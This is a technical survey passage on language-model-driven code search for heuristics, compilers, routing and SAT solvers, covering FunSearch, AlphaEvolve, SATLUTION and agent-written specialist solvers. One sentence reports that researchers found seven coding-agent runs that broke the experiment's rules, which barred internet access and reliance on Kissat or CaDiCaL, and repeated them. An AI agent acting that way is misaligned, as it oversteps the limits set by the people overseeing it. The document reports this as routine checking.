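These are the numbers of bins the two rules need if each bin holds 10:

| Items, in order | Best fit | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 5, 3, 4, 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 6, 5, 3, 5, 1 | 2 | 3 |

In both rows, the first two items leave one bin with room for 4 and another with room for 5. Best fit puts the 3 in the first bin, which leaves a gap of 1. The new rule puts it in the second, which leaves gaps of 4 and 2. The last two items in the first row fill these gaps exactly, but those in the second row would have suited best fit. The new rule therefore scores well only if most test problems resemble the first row, and it may do badly on others.

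This example is invented, but FunSearch did find bin-packing rules that beat widely used ones on well-studied distributions of item sizes. Its searches took about a million proposals from the language model. FunSearch develops several separate populations of programs to keep the programs from becoming too similar, and occasionally replaces those in the worst half of the populations with copies of good programs from the others.

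Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast language model over a better but slower one and found that the exact choice made little difference. They point out that code is easier to deploy than a neural network, which typically needs special hardware and is hard to check against a specification.

### Sorting routines in LLVM's library

AlphaDev, an earlier DeepMind system, wrote code by reinforcement learning instead of with a language model. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, set it the task of sorting a few numbers as a game. In each move AlphaDev adds one processor instruction, and its reward depends on whether the program sorts correctly and how short or fast it is. These are the numbers of instructions in the shortest programs it found:

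| Task | AlphaDev | Best human version |
|---|---|---|
| Sort exactly 3 numbers | 17 | 18 |
| Sort exactly 4 | 28 | 28 |
| Sort exactly 5 | 42 | 46 |
| Sort up to 3 | 21 | 33 |
| Sort up to 4 | 37 | 66 |
| Sort up to 5 | 63 | 115 |

The usual method for sorting three numbers computes the smallest of *A*, *B* and *C* after an earlier step has ensured that *B* is no larger than *C*. Computing only the smaller of *A* and *B* gives the same result and saves one instruction.

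The programs in the last three rows branch, so a shorter program isn't always faster. When AlphaDev optimized measured time instead of length, its versions of these three were 4 to 6 percent faster than the human ones.

LLVM's standard C++ library adopted the routines for sorting exactly three, four and five numbers. The library kept its general sorting method, which calls these routines after dividing a long list into small pieces. Mankowitz and colleagues report that the new library code was up to 70 percent faster for five numbers but only about 1.7 percent faster for lists of more than 250,000. Saving four of 46 instructions can hardly explain a 70 percent gain, so the library's previous routine was probably much slower than the best human-written version.

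Unlike a bin-packing rule, these sorting routines can't depend much on the examples used in the search. A routine that sorts exactly three numbers runs the same instructions whatever the numbers are, and the evaluator can test every possible order.

### Scheduling, kernels and compiler rules at Google

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, can change whole programs instead of a single function. The user supplies instructions, a seed program and an evaluator, and AlphaEvolve returns only the best correct programs to its database (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026).

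Google used AlphaEvolve on Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres, a task that resembles bin packing. AlphaEvolve wrote a new function for scoring how well a machine suits a job, and the rest of Borg stayed in place. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that the function recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources.

AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for choosing tile sizes in a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Google's Gemini models. The rule made the kernel 23 percent faster on average than the experts' rule did. If the kernel accounted for a tenth of training time, the whole run would take about 2 percent less time. Both gains come from Google's own systems, so outsiders can't check the baselines, and the results don't show how well the rules would work elsewhere.

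Magellan uses AlphaEvolve to rewrite decision rules in the LLVM compiler, and its C++ inlining rule did about as well as Google's neural network on production programs. Chen and colleagues started that search from a rule that never inlines anything. The language model writes the logic but leaves numbers such as thresholds open, and a conventional tuning program then looks for good values. Tuning the numbers separately reduced the share of invalid candidates from more than 65 percent to 13 percent, mainly because the tuner can try many values without a new program from the language model.

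Even without the tuning program, the rule made the search application used for training 5.23 percent smaller than LLVM's manual rule did. A version limited to 38 precomputed features, like those a neural network would receive, reached 4.27 percent. Much of the gain comes from inlining functions that the application calls only once. The advantage was between 5.75 and 5.95 percent on versions of the application from four consecutive months.

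The new rule has 143 lines of code, compared with 2,115 for the manual one. The comparison favors the new rule because it only has to reduce size, while LLVM's code also serves other goals. As with the neural network, the rest of the compiler stays the same, including its check on whether it may inline a call.

Improving speed was much harder. Starting from the rule that never inlines, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a rule that made the test program, Clang, run 2.4 percent slower than LLVM's rule did. The newer Gemini 3 Pro had not beaten LLVM's rule after about a week either. It got ahead, by 0.61 percent, only when Chen and colleagues gave it the best rule from the first attempt. Clang was also the program used in the search.

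Such a small gain needs confirmation on other programs. If a search times 50 equally good rules once each, with a typical error of half a percent, the apparent winner will look about 1 percent better than it is.

For register allocation, Magellan replaced the experts' rule for deciding which values to process first. Its final rule gives every value the same priority and performed 0.15 percent worse than the experts' rule. This is a useful simplification if the result holds on other programs.

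### Heuristics for planners

Language models can also write heuristics, the functions that estimate the distance to a goal and guide a planner's search. In 2025 Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp used them to write Python heuristics for individual domains. According to *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, these heuristics let otherwise weak planners compete with strong ones. Each heuristic works only in its own domain, so the approach is closer to a learned planner than to LAMA.

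Gestrin and Seipp then used code search to produce C++ heuristics for any domain. They kept the engineered planner Scorpion and replaced only its distance estimate. Three language models took turns proposing changes, and the evaluator ran each candidate on 100 tasks from ten domains. A run of 320 proposals cost roughly $16 to $33 in language model fees.

The best result is a variant of FF, the relaxed-plan estimate that LAMA uses. It adds a penalty when the relaxed plan changes the same thing more than once, and another for every goal not yet reached. In the delivery example, FF gives 3 after the truck drives to B and 4 after it drives to C, while the variant gives 8 and 11. Both of the variant's numbers are far too high, but a greedy search only needs the better state to have the lower number, and the penalties widen the difference.

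Gestrin and Seipp tested the heuristics on 720 tasks from eight domains of the 2023 learning track, always with the same greedy search:

| Heuristic | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Best evolved heuristic | 368 |
| Best engineered heuristic (additive) | 352 |
| Best heuristic evolved from FF | 352 |
| FF | 350 |

The gain of 16 tasks held on domains that Gestrin and Seipp describe as different from those used in the search. But the gain is over other heuristics, not complete planners. LAMA solved 557 of the learning track's 900 tasks, and the two omitted domains contain only 180, so LAMA must have solved at least 377 in the other eight. Replacing one of LAMA's two estimates with the evolved heuristic might still improve LAMA, but Gestrin and Seipp didn't test this.

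Optimal planning needs distance estimates that are never too high. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (Phung, Drexler and colleagues, 2026) ensures this by having the language model write a program that chooses what to simplify, instead of one that computes the estimate. The program picks patterns, which are small sets of facts that the planner keeps while ignoring all others. In the delivery task, keeping only the parcel's position gives an estimate of 2 (load and unload), which is below the true distance of 4. Keeping the truck's position as well gives exactly 4, but in large tasks the planner can't keep everything. The estimate is never too high whichever patterns the program picks, and an engineered method combines the patterns without losing this guarantee.

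For each of seven domains, a language model wrote a Python program that selects patterns. These are the numbers of tasks solved, with 30 tasks per domain:

| Domain | Language model's patterns | Partly random patterns | All useful patterns of up to three facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 16 | 12 | 16 |
| Childsnack | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Floortile | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Miconic | 4 | 3 | 20 |
| Rovers | 2 | 2 | 2 |
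| Satellite | 16 | 5 | 16 |
| Transport | 13 | 10 | 12 |
| All | 61 | 41 | 75 |

The last column shows an engineered baseline that lists patterns systematically. It does best overall only because of Miconic, where small patterns already capture how passengers and floors interact. Another engineered method solved 74 tasks, including seven in Floortile.

The partly random patterns keep the goal facts and the size of each pattern but replace the other facts with random ones. They solved 20 fewer tasks, so the language model's choices clearly contributed, unlike the network's predictions in some of the re-evaluated graph solvers. The training and test tasks come from different collections but the same domains, so the experiment doesn't test whether the programs work in new domains.

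### New parts for a routing solver

*PyVRP+* (Malik, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to rewrite three parts of PyVRP, an open-source program for planning vehicle routes. PyVRP uses hybrid genetic search, the same general method as HGS. It keeps a collection of route plans, combines two of them into a new one, improves the new plan with many small changes, and removes plans that are poor or too similar to others. GPT-4.1 wrote new rules for choosing which two plans to combine, deciding which plans to keep, and penalizing plans that break a constraint. The routines that combine and improve plans stayed as experts had written them.

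The search used only travelling-salesman problems, which have one vehicle and no delivery times. Malik and colleagues then tested the three rules together on six other kinds of routing problem, with 60 instances of each:

| Problem | Reduction in cost | Original time | New time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles with limited capacity | 0.33% | 9.55 s | 9.11 s |
| One stop per group of customers | 2.01% | 0.87 s | 1.89 s |
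| Several depots, delivery times | 1.45% | 12.43 s | 9.74 s |
| Optional customers, delivery times | 2.48% | 7.92 s | 4.19 s |
| Deliveries, then pickups | 0.66% | 14.07 s | 13.85 s |
| Delivery times | 2.70% | 17.03 s | 14.66 s |

This is good evidence that the gain carries over to different problems. Each rule took only three to four hours and $15 to $20 in fees to develop. Almost all of the improvement comes from the rule for choosing which plans to combine.

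However, all these runs lasted less than 20 seconds on average. The new rules may mainly help PyVRP find good routes sooner, and the original could catch up in a longer run. On the second problem, the new version took more than twice as long as the original.

In the training results, the new penalty rule reduced costs by 0.12 percent on the travelling-salesman problems, which have no capacity limits or delivery times to violate. That gain is probably noise, so similarly small gains elsewhere are weak evidence of improvement.

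### How much the search method matters

Code-search systems have come to use several populations, elaborate selection rules and mixtures of language models. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares one of these systems, ShinkaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. The first generates many separate programs with a language model and keeps the best. The second works in rounds and gives the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors.

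Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten difficult optimization tasks, with 50 programs per method. The second method matched or beat it on six of nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 each. ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each mathematical problem because of the cost, so the individual results on those problems are uncertain.

Human input to the search made a larger difference. When packing circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve matched its best published result in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, but in one of three without them. For one mathematical bound, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all the methods tested improved the known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem, both simple methods and ShinkaEvolve reached 0.3482.

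Malik and colleagues found something similar in PyVRP. When they removed both the expert advice and the instructions to diagnose weaknesses before writing code, the new rule for choosing plans was worse than the original on three of the six problems.

Known algorithms also make good examples to include in a prompt. In *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that example code and the instructions attached to it influence the generated code more than other parts of the prompt. They then put established algorithms in the prompt and used the simplest possible search, which keeps one program and replaces it whenever a new one is better. This combination had the best average rank against six other methods in five of six pairings of benchmark and language model.

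Gestrin and Seipp's best heuristic came from a search that started with an almost empty heuristic, and three of the nine searches of this kind reached higher training scores than any search that started from FF. Although these results seem to point the other way, the best heuristic was itself a version of FF, which the language models had evidently learned from their training data. The search therefore still drew on expert knowledge.

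## SAT solvers edited or written by language models

SAT solving suits code search well because a solver's speed is easy to measure and other programs can check its answers. Language models have also trained on published SAT research and open-source solvers. The main obstacle was the size of engineered solvers. Kissat and CaDiCaL, two leading ones from the same team, were too long for earlier models to read at once, and a change in one function could break others. The first projects therefore let the model rewrite only a few functions. Later projects let it edit whole solvers, and in 2026 coding agents wrote new solvers from scratch.

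### Seven functions in a descendant of MiniSat

AutoSAT has a language model rewrite selected heuristics in a simplified CDCL solver. *AutoSAT* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting solvers beat MiniSat and its tuned versions on 12 of 19 sets of formulas, but beat Kissat and its tuned versions on only four.

Several of the same researchers also built AutoModSAT, which Sun, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe in *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models*. They started from MiniSat and added rephasing, which occasionally resets the values that the solver tries first. They then put seven decisions into separate functions, such as when to restart, when to delete learned clauses, and how to score variables. For each set of formulas, the search goes through these steps:

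1. The program tests changes to one function at a time on half of the formulas. It drops functions whose changes slow the solver down, which usually leaves about four.
2. A language model writes a new version of one of the remaining functions, and two further agents evaluate and repair the code.
3. The program runs the changed solver and keeps the change if PAR-2 falls. It asks for up to 50 new versions.

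One of the new functions controls restarts. MiniSat undoes all its decisions at a restart, while the new function sets how many to undo by comparing the average quality of recently learned clauses with the long-run average. It uses the quality measure from the solver Glucose, where lower is better. Suppose the solver has made 40 decisions, the recent average is 6 and the long-run average is 4.8. The ratio is 1.25, above the function's threshold of 1.2, so the solver undoes all 40. If the ratio were between 1 and 1.2, it would undo 20, and if the ratio were below 1, it would undo only the last one. Sun and colleagues warn that constants such as 1.2 came from the language model without explanation. The function also stores its averages in a way that could cause errors if several solvers ran in one process.

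These are some of the PAR-2 scores, in seconds, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula. The tuned Kissat uses parameters found with SMAC.

| Formulas | MiniSat | Seven-function solver before the search | Kissat | Tuned Kissat | AutoModSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register allocation | 8,823 | 7,149 | 8,501 | 6,303 | 1,178 |
| Hamiltonian cycles | 652 | 581 | 457 | 295 | 133 |
| Hash-table safety | 92 | 83 | 457 | 455 | 61 |
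| Minesweeper | 9.9 | 9.2 | 145 | 48 | 7.3 |
| Argumentation (2024) | 2,887 | 2,738 | 540 | 170 | 233 |
| Zamkeller puzzle | 5,721 | 3,473 | 2,219 | 488 | 2,053 |

AutoModSAT had the best score on eight of the 11 sets. However, plain MiniSat was already five times faster than Kissat on the hash-table formulas and 15 times faster on Minesweeper, so most of AutoModSAT's lead over Kissat on those two sets comes from its starting point. The register allocation results are better evidence that the language model helped, because AutoModSAT solved 18 of those 20 formulas, while tuned Kissat solved about eight and the solver it started from solved about six.

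Changing a single parameter accounts for Kissat's improvement on the Zamkeller formulas. Switching off one kind of simplification cut its PAR-2 score from 2,230 to 496. The language model could not make this change because the switch was not in any of the seven functions it could edit.

The scores in the table probably overstate AutoModSAT's performance somewhat, since the search used every formula on which it was scored. When Sun and colleagues tested the solvers on other formulas, the gains carried over well to new formulas from the same domain but not to other domains.

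### AE-Kissat-MAB at the 2025 competition

AE-Kissat-MAB won the main track of the 2025 SAT Competition. Green and colleagues count it among the solvers whose developers used a language model to optimize existing code, which is consistent with the title of its official description, *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution and Large Language Model Collaboration*. But the contest compared finished solvers, so its results don't measure how much of the lead came from the language model.

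According to Codel and colleagues, AE-Kissat-MAB solved 327 of 400 formulas, with a PAR-2 of 2,265. Kissat-public, from Armin Biere's team, came second with 321 and a PAR-2 of 2,423. The lead came entirely from satisfiable formulas, where AE-Kissat-MAB solved 173 and Kissat-public 163. On unsatisfiable formulas, AE-Kissat-MAB solved 154, four fewer than Kissat-public, and did not place in the top three. CaDiCaL-SC2025 won that category with 161.

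A lead of six formulas is small, and results on satisfiable formulas depend more on luck because a solver can find a solution early by chance. But AE-Kissat-MAB's PAR-2 score in that category was about half the runner-up's (716 against 1,397), which is unlikely to be luck alone.

### SATLUTION edits whole solvers

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, let language models change any part of a solver. Their system, SATLUTION, comes from the chip company Nvidia. It started from five solvers of the 2024 competition and ran for about 70 cycles:

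1. A planning agent studies the code, earlier results and failures, and proposes a change.
2. A coding agent edits the solver, which can have hundreds of files, and fixes any errors that stop it from compiling.
3. The system checks the new version's answers and proofs, and discards it if they are wrong.
4. The system runs the new version on the 400 formulas of the 2024 competition and returns the results to the planning agent.

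Both agents used Claude models from Anthropic. Eleven versions crashed on some formulas, four failed the checks on their behaviour or proofs, and nine were much slower than before. Yu and colleagues wrote an initial set of rules on programming, testing and planning for the agents, and agents without these rules consistently did worse.

Yu and colleagues then ran their solvers on the formulas of the 2025 competition. The best three solved 347, 345 and 344 of them. On the same machines, AE-Kissat-MAB solved 334 and Kissat-public 331, slightly more than in the official results. Yu and colleagues call the 2025 winners "human-designed", which conflicts with Green and colleagues' account of AE-Kissat-MAB.

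SATLUTION's lead of 13 formulas is substantial, but it did not take part in the contest, and its developers ran the comparison. Green and colleagues left SATLUTION out of their tests because its code is not public. The result would also exaggerate the lead if Yu and colleagues picked the best three versions by their 2025 scores.

The training and test formulas may also overlap. Of the 400 formulas used in 2025, 184 were new and 116 came from earlier submissions that no contest had used, so none of those 300 can have been in the 2024 set. The other 100 came from the Anniversary Track, an earlier contest on old formulas, and it is unclear whether any were also in the 2024 set. Even without exact duplicates, new formulas may resemble old ones from the same family.

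SATLUTION also depended heavily on expert code. The University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals* reports that Kissat won all three main-track categories in 2024 and that the runners-up descended from earlier versions of Kissat. SATLUTION's five starting solvers therefore probably shared much of their code. The university's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals* reports that the competition gave Biere an award in 2026 for open-source solvers that many winners were built on. SATLUTION's result is evidence only that language models can improve solvers that experts have already engineered.

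### A separate solver for every family

Instead of improving one solver for all formulas, Green and colleagues had coding agents write specialists for 189 families of formulas. A family contains formulas from the same source or generator. The families come from the Global Benchmark Database, which holds 31,809 formulas from more than 20 years of competitions. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, and worked on each family like this:

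1. The researchers randomly set aside 20 percent of the family's formulas and gave the agent the rest.
2. The agent worked out what problem the formulas encode and wrote a solver for it.
3. A server ran the solver on all the formulas but reported only the results on the agent's own 80 percent.
4. The agent revised the solver, with at most ten submissions and two hours of working time.

The agents had no internet access. They could run Kissat and CaDiCaL for comparison, but the solvers they submitted had to work without them. Green and colleagues read the record of every run, found seven that broke the rules, and repeated those.

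A run cost $37 on average and took an hour and a half. The first submission arrived after 28 minutes on average, at a cost of about $11, and was already 1.7 times better than the baseline.

### Counting rooks

One of these solvers handles formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard. It detects that the constraints require more rooks than the rows can hold. A small formula might describe a board with two rows and three columns. The variables *a*, *b* and *c* stand for the squares in the top row, and *d*, *e* and *f* for the squares below them. A variable is true if its square has a rook.

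- Every column needs a rook: *a* or *d*; *b* or *e*; *c* or *f*.
- The top row can hold only one rook: not *a*, or not *b*; not *a*, or not *c*; not *b*, or not *c*.
- The bottom row has the same three clauses with *d*, *e* and *f*.

The input file contains only these nine clauses, with numbers for variables and no mention of rooks. A specialist could solve it in four steps:

1. Recover the board. The clauses with "not" connect *a*, *b* and *c* with one another and do the same for *d*, *e* and *f*, so these groups are the rows. The other three clauses are the columns.
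2. Check the pattern. If the clauses don't form a complete board, the solver answers "unknown".
3. Count. Three columns need three rooks, but two rows can hold only two, so the formula has no solution.
4. Write a proof. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the top row's clauses become *a* + *b* ≤ 1, *a* + *c* ≤ 1 and *b* + *c* ≤ 1. Adding them gives 2(*a* + *b* + *c*) ≤ 3, and since the sum is a whole number, *a* + *b* + *c* ≤ 1. The same holds for the bottom row, so there are at most two rooks. Adding up the column clauses gives at least three, a contradiction.

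This is a pigeonhole formula, which resolution can refute only with exponentially long proofs. Step 4 uses arithmetic that resolution does not allow, but VeriPB, one of the three proof formats in the experiment, does. On a large board, the specialized solver can therefore finish almost at once, while a CDCL solver would run for years.

The way a formula expresses counting constraints also affects solver speed. Green and colleagues tested pigeonhole formulas in which each hole can hold several pigeons. The simplest and longest way of writing the constraints was among the worst for general solvers, but it produced the fastest specialized solver. Compact versions add variables, which probably make the original problem harder to recognize.

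### Twelve times better, or five

Green and colleagues compared each specialist with whichever of the last four main-track winners did best on the family's training formulas. Every solver had 600 seconds per formula. These are the results on the withheld formulas:

| | Without checking time | With checking time |
|---|---|---|
| Average improvement in PAR-2 | 12.0 times | 5.0 times |
| Families where the specialist did better | 121 of 189 | 121 of 189 |
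| Families with an improvement of at least 100 times | 27% | 14% |
| Purdom formulas | 917 times better | 3.6 times worse |

The last row is an extreme example of how checking can change the result. The specialist for those formulas generates proofs quickly, but the proofs take very long to check.

The averages are geometric means, so a few enormous improvements raise them a lot. If four families improve by factors of 1,000, 10, 1 and 1, the geometric mean is 10, even though two didn't improve. On one family of parity formulas, the ratio was about 323,000. If the best winner failed on every formula in that family and so scored 1,200 seconds, the specialist took about four milliseconds. On 68 of the 189 families, the specialist was no better than the baseline.

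Three agents worked on each family, one per proof format, and the average improvements of 12 and 5 times count only the specialist with the best training results. Those three runs cost about $111 per family. A single run cost about $37 and improved PAR-2 by 4.4 times on average.

Paying an agent to write a specialist solver is worthwhile only if the user has enough formulas to solve. Suppose an existing solver takes 300 seconds per formula, a specialist takes 60, and a processor core costs 5 cents an hour. The specialist saves a third of a cent per formula, so a $37 run pays for itself after about 11,000 formulas. Green and colleagues simulated the time needed instead, and found that writing a specialist was the best choice for most families when the workload exceeded 2,000 formulas, even counting the wait for the agent.

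A baseline that also tuned a solver for each family would be harder to beat. Green and colleagues chose among four finished solvers, but the Zamkeller results show that changing one parameter can make Kissat 4.5 times better on a family. Tuning would probably reduce many of the smaller gains, but it could not match the rook specialist because it leaves Kissat's way of reasoning largely unchanged.

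### What the specialists borrowed

Green and colleagues had language models classify nearly 500,000 lines of code from 567 specialist programs written by the agents, and concluded that the programs combined known techniques from the literature rather than introducing new algorithms. About 61 percent construct a solution or proof directly from the structure of the problem. CDCL appears in 57.5 percent, but only 16 percent rely on it alone. Many recover graphs (41 percent), circuits (39 percent) or counting constraints (28 percent) from the clauses.

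The researchers also contributed expert knowledge through the prompt, in which they told the agents to reconstruct the original problem and suggested methods such as matching, Gaussian elimination and the use of symmetry. The database's maintainers had already sorted the formulas into families. A company with a mixed stream of formulas would have to sort them first.

Most of these formulas had been public for years, so some of them, or the programs that generate them, may have been in GPT-5.6 Sol's training data. Withholding a fifth of the formulas from the agent does not rule this out. Either way, the checkers accept only correct solutions and proofs.

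### The AI rules and winners of 2026

The SAT Competition introduced separate sub-tracks for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers in 2026. These solvers face the same limits and proof requirements as other entrants but can't win the regular prizes. Each track instead has an award for the best AI-generated and AI-tuned solver. AE-Kissat-MAB would probably have counted as AI-tuned under these rules, and Kissat-public would then have won the 2025 gold medal.

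Green and colleagues state that a general solver built from over a hundred prototype specialists "won the SAT track" in 2026. This can't mean the main track overall, because they also list satsuma-iter+kissat as that year's overall winner. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by SAtRes, a Karlsruhe research group that took part in other tracks, lists the same winner.

The claim most likely refers to satisfiable formulas, because the 2025 results call that category "SAT" and rank it separately from "UNSAT", but it could refer to a sub-track for AI-generated solvers. In either case, the rules excluded the solver from the regular prizes. The competition's proceedings were not yet available when Green and colleagues wrote, so the category and the size of the lead remain uncertain.

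SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* bars simple combinations of solvers by different groups, but exempts solvers that the entrants wrote entirely themselves. A collection of more than a hundred solvers that one team's agents wrote presumably falls under this exemption. The collection also has an advantage on familiar families of formulas. More than half of the formulas in 2025 were old, and if the 2026 mix was similar, many may have come from families for which the team already had a specialized solver.

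The overall winner also exploits structure, but with an engineered tool, Satsuma, which looks for symmetries in a formula and adds clauses that exclude equivalent solutions. On the small chessboard, swapping the two rows leaves the formula unchanged, so a solver can require the first column's rook to be in the top row and skip half of the search. Anders and colleagues (2026) report in *Satsuma* that the tool speeds up Kissat on the previous year's competition formulas. Satsuma looks for several common kinds of symmetry in any formula, so it does not need a separate program for each family.

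### New formulas, new families and real programs

The specialists did almost as well on withheld formulas from the same family as on the training formulas, with a median PAR-2 only 1 percent higher. The worst failure was on a family of colouring problems that included a single shuffled formula, with its variables renamed and its clauses reordered. That formula happened to be withheld, so the agent had never seen such a case. The specialist scored about 10,000 times worse than the baseline, but 14 times better when that formula was excluded.

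On families other than their own, most specialists return "unknown", and only 27 of the 189 attempted more than half of those families. A user still needs a general solver such as Kissat for a new family, at least until an agent has written a specialist for it.

In these tests on other families, the checkers rejected the answers for only seven pairs of specialist and family. Six rejections came from an error in one of the checking tools. The seventh came from a specialist for circuit routing that read long lines in 64-kilobyte blocks. If a minus sign fell at the end of a block, the program lost it and read "not *x*" as "*x*". Ordinary tests could easily miss such a rare error, so agent-written solvers need a check on every answer.

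Green and colleagues also put specialists into five real systems. They trained each specialist on formulas from some of the system's tasks, then ran it on new tasks. In the table, ratios above 1 mean the specialist was faster than the system's usual solver. The ratios cover only tasks that the usual solver completed and that the specialist completed both with and without checking.

| System and task | Without checking | With checking | New tasks completed without checking |
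|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan, comparing circuits | 3.47 | 2.17 | 8 of 16 |
| OpenROAD scripts, comparing circuits | 2.81 | 1.21 | 32 of 32 |
| CBMC, verifying C programs | 0.38 | 0.11 | 14 of 15 |
| Kani, verifying Rust programs | 0.76 | 0.59 | 4 of 7 |
| Conda, choosing software packages | 1.20 | 0.89 | 3 of 4 |

The usual solvers completed every task in the first four rows and three of the four in the last. The specialists were clearly faster at comparing circuits, although the OpenTitan specialist could not handle half of the new tasks. The Kani specialist had been more than ten times better than the baseline on withheld formulas, but it made the whole system slower. Kani and CBMC normally keep their solver running between related queries to reuse earlier work, but the specialists restart for each one. The specialists also spend time writing proofs, which these systems don't require.

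The comparison used pycosat, an older option, as Conda's usual solver. Conda can also use libmamba, a program engineered specifically for package dependencies. On the two new tasks that the specialist completed both with and without checking, libmamba was about 19 times faster than the specialist without checking.

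## Comparison across domains: what separates slow gains from sudden catch-up

In image classification, machine translation, Go and protein structure prediction, learned methods overtook older systems within a few years. Comparing these fields with SAT solving, mixed-integer programming, planning, compilers and chip placement may help explain why learning took longer to make a difference there, and why that changed for planning and SAT in 2025 and 2026.

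### Four quick takeovers

| Field | Measure | Older methods | Learned method | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Right label not among five guesses | 26.2% (2012) | 16.4% (2012) | About 5% for a trained person |
| Translation, English to French | Rating out of 6 | 4.93 (2016) | 5.30 (2016) | 5.50 for human translators |
| Go | Games won against other programs | – | 494 of 495 (2016) | – |
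| Protein structure, hardest targets | Median accuracy out of 100 | About 40 (2016) | Almost 60 (2018), 87 (2020) | About 90 for a laboratory experiment |

The image results come from an annual contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports error rates of 28.2 and 25.8 percent for the winners of 2010 and 2011, which fed hand-designed descriptions of edges and textures into trained classifiers. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto entered a deep neural network, later known as AlexNet, that learned directly from the pixels. A year later the vast majority of entries used deep networks. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the 2015 winner's error rate as 3.57 percent, lower than a trained person's.

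In translation, the older phrase-based systems also learned from data. They collected matching phrases from translated texts and combined them using expert-designed components. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) lists scores of 31.5 for an earlier neural network, 37.0 for a phrase-based system and 41.2 for Google's neural system on BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with human translations. In human ratings across six language directions, Google's neural system closed between 58 and 87 percent of the gap between the company's phrase-based system and human translators.

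Adding expert knowledge to the older systems did not stop neural systems from overtaking them. *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena, 2017) compared three systems for translating English into Croatian, which has complex word endings. Adding grammatical information to a phrase-based system reduced its errors by 20 percent. A neural system without any grammatical information made 54 percent fewer errors than the original phrase-based system, although it left out words more often.

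Translation also went through a phase of learned components, but it was short. *The AMU-UEDIN Submission to the WMT16 News Translation Task* (2016) describes a phrase-based system containing neural networks, which was the best Russian–English entry in its category that year. In the same contest and category, the purely neural systems in *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016) came first or tied for first in seven of eight directions. *The University of Edinburgh's Neural MT Systems for WMT17* (2017) reports ties for first in 11 of 12 directions.

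Go programs before 2016 judged a position mainly by playing out many fast, partly random games from it. DeepMind's AlphaGo kept a tree search but added neural networks that suggested moves and evaluated positions. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, beat that version 100–0.

The protein results come from CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Older methods assembled fragments of known structures and used approximate energy formulas to choose among the candidates. DeepMind's AlphaFold won in 2018, and a redesigned version won by a much larger margin in 2020.

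These takeovers look more sudden if measured from the first strong result. Neural networks were already recognizing handwritten digits around 1990, more than 20 years before AlexNet.

### Stockfish keeps its search

The developers of the chess program Stockfish replaced only one of its engineered components with a learned one. Stockfish's search needs a score for each position it considers, and until 2020 the program computed this score with rules that experts had written and tuned. In August 2020, as Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* describes, the developers added a small neural network to compute the score. In 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. It took 63 percent of the available points, which corresponds to a gain of 93 Elo rating points. All the changes in the previous release, Stockfish 11, had together gained 50 Elo points.

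The network was slower than the old rules. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* reports that the program's speed fell from about 100 million positions a second to 50 million, so the better scores had to make up for searching half as many positions. A large network would have slowed it far more. Leela Chess Zero, a rival program with a deep network and a different kind of search, evaluates about 40,000 positions a second.

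Stockfish's network is fast because a move changes very little of its input:

1. It has one input for every combination of a king's square, another piece's type and that piece's square, or about 41,000 inputs for each king.
2. Each input has a stored list of 256 numbers. The network adds up the lists for all the pieces on the board, up to 30 without the kings.
3. When a knight moves, the program subtracts the list for its old square and adds the one for its new square. This takes 512 additions or subtractions for each king, compared with up to 7,680 for starting again. A capture changes one more list, and only a king move requires a larger recalculation.
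4. Three much smaller layers turn the results into a score.

The stored lists work because a knight on a given square means the same thing in every game. In SAT, variable 17 has a different role in every formula, so a network has to work out that role from the clauses each time. The closest equivalents in SAT solvers are VSIDS and learning-rate branching. They also update a few numbers as the search proceeds, but they learn only from the current formula.

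The network first learned to predict the scores that Stockfish's own handwritten evaluation gave after a moderately deep search, much as branching networks imitate the slower strong-branching rule. Stockfish 16.1 dropped the handwritten evaluation completely. Stockfish 19 uses hundreds of billions of training positions scored by a Leela network, and its developers report that Stockfish still wins the main engine championships. The strongest chess program now evaluates positions with a learned network but still uses an engineered search.

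### Seven possible explanations

Each of these conditions could plausibly make it easier for a learned method to overtake an engineered one:

- Rules from data: nobody can write down exactly what makes an answer right, so a program has to infer it from examples. Nobody can define a cat in terms of pixels, but a SAT formula states its problem completely.
- Room to improve: the older system is clearly far from the best possible result.
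- Affordable calls: running the model takes little time compared with the decision it makes. Google's translation network took about 0.2 seconds per sentence on an ordinary processor, while a SAT solver makes a decision in microseconds.
- No proof: users accept a good answer without a guarantee.
- Similar instances: new problems resemble the training problems.
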